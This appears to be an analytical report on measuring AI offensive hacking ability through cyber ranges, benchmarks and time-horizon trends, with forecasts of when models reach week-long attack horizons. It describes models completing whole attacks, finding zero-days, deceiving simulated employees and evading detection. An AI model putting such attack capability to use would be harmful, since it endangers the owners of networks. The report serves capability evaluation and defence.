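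AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The two strongest models solved Zero Energy in every completed run the first time AISI used it, so the success rate cannot show which is better. It shows only a large improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since passing a range doesn't show the limit of what a model can do.

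### Why a few ranges can't yield a horizon

The Last Ones takes a person an estimated 20 hours, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it six times in ten. AISI has too few ranges to conclude from this that the model's 50% horizon is a little over 20 hours.

A single range may be unusually easy or hard for a model. If hacking ranges behave like the METR tasks near GPT-5's horizon, a range exactly as long as the model's true horizon has a one-in-three chance of producing a perfect score and a one-in-three chance of producing zero. Either score would make the horizon look much longer or shorter than it is.

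Repeating the runs doesn't solve this. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%, but they provide almost no information about its success rate on another network that would take people just as long. One run on each of 12 different ranges would be far more useful for estimating a horizon.

The ranges must also differ in length. The logistic curve has two unknowns, h₅₀ and b, so two ranges of different lengths are enough to calculate them. But the curve will pass through any two points as long as the longer range has the lower success rate, which would leave no data to check whether the result is reasonable. If the longer range suited the model better, the fitted curve would slope the wrong way.

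A range is better suited to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model meets the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's safety policy. One criterion is that the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal. One convincing demonstration is enough to show this, so no scale is needed. AISI concluded that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

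### What steps, dollars and hours can measure

Counting the steps a model completes gives partial credit, so AISI can compare models that never finish. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones without completing it, which a pass/fail score would record as zero. AISI can also plot average steps against tokens used to show how much further each model gets with more tokens.

One step may take an expert five minutes and the next an afternoon, however, so completing 22 of the 32 steps (69%) doesn't mean that Mythos Preview did 69% of 20 hours of work. Because the steps form a chain, a model that gets stuck on a hard one also leaves its ability on the later ones unmeasured, as happened on Cooling Tower. The count also can't go above 32. And if the designers haven't planted a route, different agents can take different paths, which makes any fixed list of steps hard to apply.

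Cost per solve still distinguishes models after they all reach 100%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra cost 2.6 times as much per solve as GPT-6.2 Astra. More people can afford a cheaper attack, and one attacker can repeat it against more targets. But cost per solve depends on prices as well as skill, so if OpenAI halved its price per token, it would halve with no change in the model. It is also undefined for a model that never succeeds, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

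The hours in the Zero Energy results are running times, not human working times, so GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours doesn't mean that it has a 15-hour horizon. A network that takes the model 15 hours might take a human team weeks, or only two days if it suits people better. Running time also depends on the speed of the chips and on how much work the agent does in parallel. Defenders can use running times to judge how long they would have to notice and stop an attack.

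None of the three measures puts weak and strong models on a common scale, which is the horizon's main advantage. Cost and running time can show progress between two models that both pass the same range, and steps can show progress between two that both fail it. When the range changes, new results can't be compared directly with old ones. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones, for example, but cannot put a precise number on the difference.

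### Tests that still leave room

Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. The agent gets an objective that a computer can check, and must either find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

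The table combines these results with those from Irregular's other tests, including one of GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from early 2026, reported in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks (narrow tasks) | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (narrow tasks) | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection (narrow tasks) | 53% | 51% | 52% |
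| CyScenarioBench | 0% | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | – | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | – | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | – | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | – | 0% | 0% |

FrontierCyber is still hard enough to test stronger models, since GPT-6 Astra failed 140 of the challenges. But its difficulty levels are a poor substitute for human time. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved more of the Hard ones than the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. A curve fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol's results on these three levels would be nearly flat, with success rising slightly as difficulty increased.

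The size of the improvement also depends on the difficulty level. In a logistic model, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by roughly the same factor at every difficulty level. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, however, the odds rose 10-fold on Easy challenges, 2.4-fold on Medium and 3.1-fold on Hard, so no single number of doublings in time horizon describes the improvement at all three levels.

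A test without planted vulnerabilities may also include challenges that have no solution, whereas CTF authors know that the flag is reachable. When an agent fails to break into current software, it may lack the skill, or the software may have no exploitable flaw. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The zero on Elite challenges fits that conclusion, but the same score could result if some of the targets were unbreakable. Nobody could supply a human completion time for an unbreakable target either.

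The targets also change. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile device. Irregular is reporting them to the parties responsible. Once the makers fix a flaw, a later model tested on the latest version faces a harder challenge. Irregular rightly compared both OpenAI models on the same snapshot of the benchmark, but a snapshot becomes less representative of current software as it ages.

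Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests whether a model can complete a whole attack. Its designers analyse real incidents and record the attackers' decisions and constraints as attack trees, which are diagrams of possible paths with the conditions for each step. They then build new networks around those trees. Some include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, or meeting recordings that contain a password. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the solutions in training.

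GPT-5.3 Codex completed none of these scenarios, even though Lyptus measured a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for it on mostly narrow tasks. It often found a plausible way in but lost track over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption was wrong. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Its average success rate was 59%, so the test can still measure some improvement. But there were no successes at the start of the year, and the test may soon be too easy to measure further progress.

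Scores have barely changed only on the evasion tasks. The three models scored between 51% and 53% on them, while their other narrow scores rose to 100%. The models may not be getting better at avoiding detection, or the set may consist mostly of tasks that every model solves and tasks that none can. An average can't distinguish these explanations, but repeated runs on each task would.

### Scoring difficulty without a stopwatch

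Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a scale that needs no human timings. The designers divide an attack into steps and score each one from 0 to 10 on five skills: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, gathering information, avoiding detection and manipulating people. A written guide defines the scores. For the breadth of a search, for example, 0 means the task supplies the exact address to attack, and 10 means the target actively hides its traces. A sixth skill, planning, gets one score for the whole attack.

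A single step has the score

s = ln(Σ e^c − 4)

where c is the score on each of the five skills, and subtracting 4 removes the contribution of the skills that score zero. A step that scores 3.0 on exploit writing and 1.9 on avoiding detection comes out at 3.2. The same formula combines the steps into a score for the whole attack, with the number subtracted changed to one less than the number of steps, and a fifth of the planning score is then added.

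This arithmetic resembles adding up working times. If e^s were proportional to the time a step takes, the sum would be proportional to the attack's total time, and its logarithm would be the logarithm of that time plus a constant. Ten equally difficult steps would score about 2.3 points more than one, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. SOLVE+ could therefore extend a horizon-style curve to tasks that nobody has timed, by using an attack's score in place of the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis.

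The result would be in points, though, and Irregular presents a point as an increase in difficulty, not a number of hours. A series in points could show that models are improving, but it would give a doubling time only if someone established how much human time a point represents. The scores are also partly subjective, so Irregular requires peer review before using a new scenario. Like the FrontierCyber levels, the scores reflect how hard a task should be for people, and GPT-6 Astra's results show that such predictions can be a poor match for a model's success rate.

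For example, Irregular scored a ten-step attack based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The eighth step, moving to another machine, scores 3.4, and the ninth, collecting data there, scores 0.8. If e^s did represent work, the eighth step would take about 13 times as much work as the ninth, which illustrates why the average number of steps completed is hard to interpret.

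### Building and timing tasks that take weeks

The direct solution is to add longer tasks to the suite. According to Irregular, a complete hacking operation can take an expert weeks or months. Suitable tasks therefore exist in principle, but they are expensive to build and even more expensive to time.

If AISI wanted six tasks at each of three lengths (40, 80 and 160 hours, or one, two and four working weeks), having one person attempt each task would take 1,680 hours. Having three people attempt each would take 5,040 hours, twice the time people spent attempting the tasks in METR's original suite. At the $200 an hour that the Stanford study offered, this would cost about $1 million, not including the cost of building the tasks. If some experts gave up after two weeks, AISI would still pay for their time but have no completion time to record.

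Competitions can't provide these times. Ghanem points out that much of the work in a real attack, such as searching a large network for something useful, is too boring for anyone to put in a contest. Yet the boring parts are among the most important to measure, because machines may have their largest advantage over people there.

Timing each step separately and adding the results would be cheaper, but it would underestimate how long the whole task takes. A person who is told to carry out step 17 doesn't spend days on false leads before discovering that step 17 exists. Part of a long task's length also comes from having to remember and connect what happened earlier, which is why METR treats a thousand short maths problems as short tasks rather than one long one.

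Building the networks is slow for similar reasons. A program can generate a network by combining standard vulnerabilities, but it is bad at creating coherent clues, such as a document on one machine that describes the layout of another part of the network, so people have to design them. The specialists who can do this are mostly busy protecting real networks, and most existing ranges are for training people or testing older kinds of software.

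Models improve while a range is being built. If horizons double every 4.7 months, which is AISI's latest estimate at its standard cap, they slightly more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. With a slope of 0.69, a range that the best model would have solved half the time when work began would be solved about 68% of the time when it opened. Designers therefore have to aim well beyond current models, where they have no results for judging whether a range is too hard or just hard enough.

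Long tests are also hard to run. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it. Twelve runs at the median of 15.4 hours add up to about 185 hours, but four days contain only 96, so AISI must have run several copies of the network at once. Each copy also has to start clean, or a model could get credit for progress made in an earlier run. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on a target.

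## Do general time horizon trends predict the cyber ones?

AISI has not published a hacking horizon since July 2026, but METR updated its own horizon series, which mostly uses software engineering and machine learning tasks, in November. If hacking follows the same trend, METR's figures can be used in place of the missing ones. Over the same recent period, horizons in the two series have grown at nearly the same rate, but their lengths have differed by anything from almost nothing to a factor of 15. Too few models appear in both series to show whether jumps in one accompany jumps in the other.

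### METR's latest figures

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the enlarged suite of 228 tasks in January. The update barely changed the doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2019, from 195.8 days to 196.5, but it shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same. In March, METR corrected the fitting penalty that had flattened its curves, which cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

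The enlarged suite soon became too easy as well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, already described it as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and that human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable. The last model METR added to the series on this suite was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. The models METR had not measured included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

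The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses harder tasks. Some would take people far longer than anything in the old suite, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

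| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours, after the correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, had already estimated that pace for recent models. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

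### Growth rates over matching periods

Both trends steepened around 2024, so comparing a long period for one with a short period for the other mostly measures the steepening. Hacking looks faster than the general trend if Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 is compared with METR's original seven months. It looks less than half as fast if Lyptus's 9.8 months since 2019 is compared with METR's 131 days since 2023. The results are more consistent when the periods match as closely as the published figures allow.

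| Period | Success rate | Doubling time for hacking | Doubling time for METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 50% | 5 months (Peters), 9.8 months (Lyptus) | 6.5 months |
| Since 2023 (METR) or 2024 (Lyptus) | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months (AISI) | 4.2 months |

Over the whole period since 2019, the two hacking estimates fall on either side of METR's. Peters wrote that his five-month doubling time almost matched METR's seven months, but over the 67 months between GPT-2 and the newest model in his study, the shorter doubling time gives 14 times as much growth. Much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about GPT-2's horizon, which doesn't affect trends that start in 2024.

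The comparison since late 2024 is the best one available, because AISI calculated both doubling times at the same success rate and left Mythos Preview out of both. For software, it used METR's data from o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, onward. From September 2024 to February 2026, hacking horizons would have grown about 12-fold at 4.7 months per doubling, and software horizons about 17-fold at 4.2 months. The half-month gap between the doubling times could easily be noise, since leaving out a single model moved AISI's hacking estimate by up to 0.6 months, and METR's change of task suite in January moved its own recent doubling time by more than a month.

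Token budgets may also explain the half-month difference. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, while AISI uses a fixed cap, which makes its trend flatter. With larger budgets, the hacking trend might match or overtake METR's.

The agreement between the two trends is harder to interpret because Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for models between 2 and 30 minutes. Much of METR's recent growth was in that range. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, so at 4.2 months per doubling, the best models of September 2024 would have had a horizon of about four minutes. If hacking tasks get steadily harder over the same range, equal doubling times would mean that hacking skill had grown faster than general skill.

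Time horizons in other fields have grown similarly from different starting points. METR has found exponential trends in several domains with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Clark describes an MIT study that collected 17,000 ratings from workers on text-based job tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the task length at which models succeeded half the time rose from three or four hours to a week, doubling every 4.3 months if a week is 40 working hours. At a 70% success rate, the length rose from one minute to one hour, doubling every two and a half months. Success rates hardly fell as tasks got longer, so a small improvement in success greatly lengthened the horizon.

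### Why was the hacking horizon so much shorter?

Peters compared his six-minute estimate for cyber tasks with METR's one-hour estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but his best models were newer. One of them, o3, had a horizon of 92 minutes on METR's tasks as of August 2025, so the gap for the same model was about 15-fold instead of tenfold. Later comparisons give much smaller gaps.

| Comparison | Hacking | METR's tasks | Ratio |
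|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 50% | about 6 minutes (Peters) | 92 minutes | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (hacking) and GPT-5 (METR), 80% | 16 minutes (AISI) | 25 minutes | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 3.2 hours (Lyptus) | 12 hours | 3.8 |
| Best models of spring 2026, 50% | 11 to 20 hours (converted from AISI's 80% figure) | at least 16 hours | 0.8 to 1.5, if METR's figure is near 16 hours |

The 92 minutes for o3 and the 25 minutes for GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that records METR's results. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a typical ratio for the older models METR measured. For Opus 4.6 the ratio was about 10. AISI's 80% horizon of roughly two hours, measured with its standard token cap, therefore converts to between 11 and 20 hours at 50%. The gap between hacking and general horizons can also depend on the success rate. Opus 4.6's 50%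 hacking horizon is barely a quarter of METR's 50% figure. If its 80% hacking horizon were a fifth as long as its 50% one, it would be 38 minutes, a little over half of METR's 70 minutes at 80%.

Human timings probably explain much of the 15-fold gap in Peters's results, because his times relied on elite competition teams. METR, by contrast, says its times likely overestimate what an expert needs, because its contractors have much less context on each task than someone who does the work daily. His short times and METR's long ones widen the gap without any difference in the models.

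The limit on tool calls mattered too. Peters stopped his agents after at most 25 tool calls, and METR's agents had no limit that tight. GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon also grew considerably when Lyptus raised its token budget.

Peters also suggested that exploits are brittle, since one wrong step can ruin them. Unlike the timings and the limits, brittleness would be a real weakness of the models, so better measurement would not remove it. But AISI's and Lyptus's tasks are also hacking tasks, and their gaps are much smaller. Those gaps might be smaller because newer models recover better from a failed step, an improvement AISI saw in models released from November 2025. Sonnet 4.5 came out before then, though, and its gap was already only 1.6. Brittleness may contribute to the 15-fold difference, but it can't explain most of it.

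Timing errors could explain even the remaining 3.8-fold gap for Opus 4.6. If the two studies' timings were off in opposite directions, each by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for METR, the errors alone would produce a 5.3-fold gap. A cleaner test would fit one horizon to the cybersecurity tasks in METR's suite and another to the rest, since METR timed people the same way on both.

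### Did the same models beat both trends?

Two series that grow exponentially will rise together even if they are unrelated, so a better test is whether a model that does unexpectedly well in one also does so in the other.

Claude Opus 4.6 was above the general trend. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours on METR's tasks. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. A doubling time of 131 days would have predicted a horizon of about seven and a half hours by then, but METR measured 12. In January, Cotra had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and a 20th percentile of 15 hours, but by March considered those forecasts much too conservative. Opus 4.6 was also above both trend lines in the Lyptus study.

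Mythos Preview was above both trends too. Adding it to METR's data shortens the doubling time from 4.2 to 4.0 months, so it must lie above METR's trend line. Its lead over AISI's hacking trend looks much larger, but the two leads are not comparable because METR's suite couldn't properly measure horizons beyond 16 hours. GPT-5.5 was also well above AISI's trend, but METR had no time horizon for it.

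That leaves two clear cases, and the trends agree in both. If beating one trend were unrelated to beating the other, both cases would still agree a quarter of the time. Both models are also recent, and when growth speeds up, new models tend to land above a line fitted to older ones. The agreement may therefore show only that both trends were accelerating.

GPT-5.3 Codex may be an exception to the pattern. Its hacking horizon was 3.1 hours, close to Opus 4.6's 3.2. On METR's tasks, Metavert ranks Opus 4.6 first with 12 hours and GPT-5.2 second with 5.9. If that ranking is complete, GPT-5.3 Codex's general horizon was no more than half of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.3 Codex would then be better at hacking, relative to Opus 4.6, than at METR's tasks, though the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's general horizon includes 5.9 hours.

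Hacking skills can also improve at different rates. Scores for evading detection on Irregular's tests stayed flat from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-6 Astra, while the longest horizon on METR's tasks grew from 12 hours to about a working week. A forecast based on the general trend would have wrongly predicted a clear improvement in evasion.

The general trend would have predicted the spring 2026 models about as well as AISI's own cyber trend. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, METR's doubling time of 4.2 months predicts an 80% hacking horizon of 45 minutes in April, and AISI's 4.7 months predicts 40 minutes. Both forecasts are less than half the roughly two hours that AISI later reported, partly because Sonnet 4.5 is a low starting point.

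If the hacking trend ran from just under three minutes in September 2024 to two hours in April 2026, its doubling time was about three and a half months. Hacking time horizons would then have grown slightly faster, instead of slightly slower, than METR's general ones, which doubled every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Two models were enough to reverse the order, so the data can't establish which is growing faster.

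### Two trends from the same models

The general and cyber trends are not independent. METR's suite has included cybersecurity tasks from the start, so its general horizon partly reflects hacking ability. Both trends also use the same companies' models and release dates, so a six-month delay in releasing a finished model moves its point six months to the right on both charts.

Peters thought the similar growth was unsurprising because the same industry developments probably drive both trends. He listed larger models, better algorithms, training on human feedback and longer reasoning before answering. Hacking also depends heavily on reading and writing code, so a model that gets better at programming should get better at much of hacking too.

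The strongest evidence for this view is that both trends steepened at about the same time. METR's doubling time over the whole period is 1.5 times its doubling time since 2023, and Lyptus's is 1.7 times its doubling time since 2024. Two unrelated series could both be exponential, but it would be a coincidence if both sped up together. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the same acceleration in several general measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks with hard-to-check answers, because easily checked tasks are natural targets for reinforcement learning.

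Hacking challenges are among the easiest tasks to check, since the agent either has the flag or doesn't. Automatic checking may therefore be the common cause of both trends, in which case the general trend would predict hacking well only where a computer can check the result. METR's November results fit this explanation. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

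Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar point with data from inside AI companies. Naam used an extrapolation that converts scores on a broad index of benchmarks into METR horizons, which gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. Critics objected that the index is a poor stand-in for METR's measure and that some internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would shorten the internal horizons, but a steady share of them would not readily explain the slower growth. If Naam is right, even a trend in software work doesn't predict other software work very well, and it should do no better for hacking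 outside a test.

### Can hacking jump on its own?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks AI's offensive cyber capability made an unusual jump in late 2026. It published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI released its Zero Energy results. The post called those results "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). METR's chart for the same period, however, shows steady exponential growth.

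Hacking ability might jump even while software skills grow smoothly. An attack with several stages fails if the agent can't do one of them, so a modest improvement at the hardest stage can turn constant failure into success. Larger token budgets also seem to help more with hacking than with software, so hacking horizons can grow without a better model if companies or attackers spend more on each attempt. A company could also separate the hacking trend from the general one by training a model on thousands of hacking challenges, or by removing security material from its training data to hold the skill back.

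A jump on a single cyber range is weak evidence of a jump in overall skill, because steady improvement can take models from no successes to a perfect score once they pass that range's difficulty. Steady improvement could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times.

On Irregular's full set of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, the odds of success rose about 3.5-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. If the odds halve each time task length doubles (a logistic slope of 0.69), that equals 1.8 doublings of the time horizon. The models came out less than five months apart, and METR's general trend of one doubling every 3.6 months would give at most 1.4 doublings in that time. The cyber horizon may therefore have grown slightly faster than the general one. But the slope comes from METR's tasks, and a slope of 0.9 would lower the estimate to 1.4 doublings.

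## How far ahead can the trend be extrapolated?

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart gives a date for any future time horizon. If the trend continues from the best models of February 2026, the published doubling times imply that agents will reach a 50% horizon of 40 hours (one working week) on hacking tasks between November 2026 and February 2029. AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and within months of its November 2025 and February 2026 estimates, progress proved faster than either had implied.

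### The formula and its inputs

If the horizon is h₀ now and doubles every D months, the number of months until it reaches H is

T = D × log₂(H / h₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach the target horizon. Going from the 3.2 hours that Lyptus measured for Claude Opus 4.6 to 40 hours is a 12.5-fold increase, or 3.6 doublings. At 5.7 months per doubling, that would take 21 months. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times, and for a starting horizon of 10.5 hours, which GPT-5.3 Codex reached when Lyptus reran its failures with ten million tokens.

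| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 4.7 months (AISI) | Every 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | Every 9.8 months (Lyptus, since 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 hours | 17 months (July 2027) | 21 months (November 2027) | 36 months (February 2029) |
| 10.5 hours | 9 months (November 2026) | 11 months (January 2027) | 19 months (September 2027) |

AISI's 4.7 months come from different tasks and an 80% success rate, so that column mixes two studies.

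The starting horizon and the doubling time matter about equally in estimating the wait for a 40-hour horizon. The wait is proportional to the doubling time but depends only on the logarithm of the starting horizon. If the horizon starts at 3.2 hours, a 10% error in the doubling time changes the wait by 10%, and a 10% error in the starting horizon changes it by about 4%. But the starting horizon is much less certain, since the larger token budget more than tripled it. That increase nearly halves the wait, about as much as replacing the slowest doubling time in the table with the fastest.

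For more distant targets, the forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Growing from 3.2 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 44 months if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months and 91 months if it doubles every 9.8. Starting from 10.5 hours shortens these times by only 8 and 17 months, respectively.

The date also depends on the required success rate. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.69, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Reaching an 80% horizon of 40 hours therefore takes two more doublings than reaching a 50% horizon of 40 hours, which adds 9, 11 or 20 months in the three columns.

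Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex are above both of Lyptus's trend lines, so extrapolating from them assumes that later models will stay equally far above the trend. If later models fall back to the trend line, they will reach a given time horizon later than this extrapolation predicts, by one doubling time for each factor of two in the current models' lead.

The best models may already have a 50% time horizon of more than 40 hours. In July, AISI estimated an 80% horizon of roughly 14 hours with 50 million tokens, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 56 hours at the same slope. However, both figures are longer than any task in AISI's suite.

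### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Peters wrote in 2025 that a six-minute horizon doubling every five months "could reach a full week in a little over five years", but his own numbers imply a shorter time. A 40-hour week is 400 times six minutes, or 8.6 doublings, which would take 3.6 years. A full 168-hour week would take 4.5 years. At METR's rate of one doubling every seven months, a 40-hour week would take 5.0 years, so Peters may have used that rate by mistake.

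This forecast is hard to check directly because Lyptus changed the human times when it reused Peters's task sets. The five-month doubling time has held up fairly well, since Lyptus and AISI later found 5.7 and 4.7 months for recent models, but the starting point has not. Lyptus's results imply a time horizon of 72 minutes in June 2025. From there, at the same doubling time, the horizon would reach a 40-hour week in 25 months instead of 43, or in mid-2027 instead of early 2029.

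AISI's results allow a better test because its token cap stayed the same and its tasks are more consistent. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, it would have been 45 minutes at the end of April 2026, two hours in November 2026 and eight hours at the end of August 2027. AISI estimated in July that the April models had reached roughly two hours, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task longer than eight hours.

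Sonnet 4.5 was probably below AISI's trend line, so extrapolating from it starts too low. For the line to reach two hours by the end of April at 4.7 months per doubling, it would have had to be at about 43 minutes in September 2025. In AISI's earlier report, the best models passed a 50% horizon of one hour by mid-2025, which suggests an 80% horizon of roughly 16 to 23 minutes by September. The low starting point therefore probably explains only part of the error.

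Cotra's January forecast for METR's general horizon was also too low. According to Thesis9, AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

Straight-line fits tend to produce this error when growth is speeding up, because the slope of a line through 17 months of data is roughly the growth rate in the middle of that period. AISI's February estimate covered September 2024 to February 2026, so it mostly reflected the pace of mid-2025.

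### Will the doubling time stay constant?

Past horizons fit a constant doubling time well. In Peters's study, a straight line explained 94% of the variation in the leading models' horizons. One plausible reason is that AI companies have increased their computing power exponentially, while many separate improvements average out into smooth growth.

However, a good fit is weak evidence that growth is steady. If eight models came out a year apart, and the horizon doubled every 13 months for the first five years and every 5.7 months for the last two, a straight line would still explain 96% of the variation, even though the growth rate more than doubled. Lyptus's data look much like this, so one constant rate since 2019 is unlikely. A constant but faster rate since late 2024 is still possible if the spring 2026 models were an isolated jump.

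Growth could also keep accelerating. As AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last. Acceleration would also follow if, by some date, AI could match experts on tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be unlimited, so it would have to grow faster than any exponential before that date.

Growth in time horizons might slow if companies can't keep increasing their computing power at the same rate, or if they run out of suitable training tasks. Short hacking puzzles with checkable answers are plentiful, but realistic networks take a long time to build. Long attacks may also require skills that models can't learn from short puzzles.

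A simple way to compare these possibilities is to let each doubling take r times as long as the one before. The wait for n doublings is then

T = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, the total wait for any number of doublings is less than D / (1 − r). With D at 4.7 months and r at 0.9, the horizon would become infinite after 47 months. The table starts from a horizon of 3.2 hours in February 2026 and gives the wait in months.

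| Target horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (one working week) | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 21 | 27 | 33 |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 29 | 44 | 67 |

The three assumptions give dates at most five months apart for a time horizon of one working week, but more than three years apart for one working year. Extrapolating a year or so ahead is therefore informative, but over four or five years the result depends mostly on the assumption about growth.

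The evidence that growth has accelerated is strong, but the cause is less clear. Growth sped up in late 2024, when the best agents' time horizons on METR's software tasks were still under an hour, so agents were probably contributing little to AI research. Reasoning models, which appeared at that time, are a better explanation. Research help from AI could have contributed to the jump in spring 2026, but AISI's data are not enough to tell whether it did.

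A single improvement such as reasoning would lead to a new constant rate, whereas AI speeding up its own development should keep shortening the doubling time. Hacking horizons doubled every 4.7 months up to February 2026, or about every three and a half months if the trend extends to the two April models. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, the odds of success then rose 3.9-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. With a slope of 0.69 in log-odds per doubling of task length, that equals about two doublings of the horizon. The models came out less than five months apart, so each doubling took under two and a half months.

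That pace is a rough estimate, because CyScenarioBench has just ten scenarios and the slope comes from METR's tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol also belongs to a cheaper product line than Astra, so the difference between them includes more than progress over time. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol was a strong model for its date. It did better than Claude Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

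There is little evidence of a slowdown so far. GPT-5.3 Codex failed every CyScenarioBench scenario in early 2026, which supported the view that long attacks need something models lack, but GPT-6 Astra overcame much of the problem later that year. The argument that computing power will cause a slowdown is harder to dismiss. The LessWrong post that estimated tenfold annual growth predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and since 2027 hasn't begun, that prediction could still prove right.

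Tests can also show a false slowdown. With a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens, measured horizons will eventually stop growing even if models keep improving, because longer tasks take more tokens just to read the material and carry out the steps. Measured horizons also level off when a test is saturated, meaning that models already solve nearly every task in it.

### When open-weight models catch up

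The trend lines describe the best closed models, and open-weight models reach the same horizons later. The simplest forecast shifts the curve to the right by a fixed lag L:

h_open(t) = h_closed(t − L)

In July 2026 AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on narrow tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

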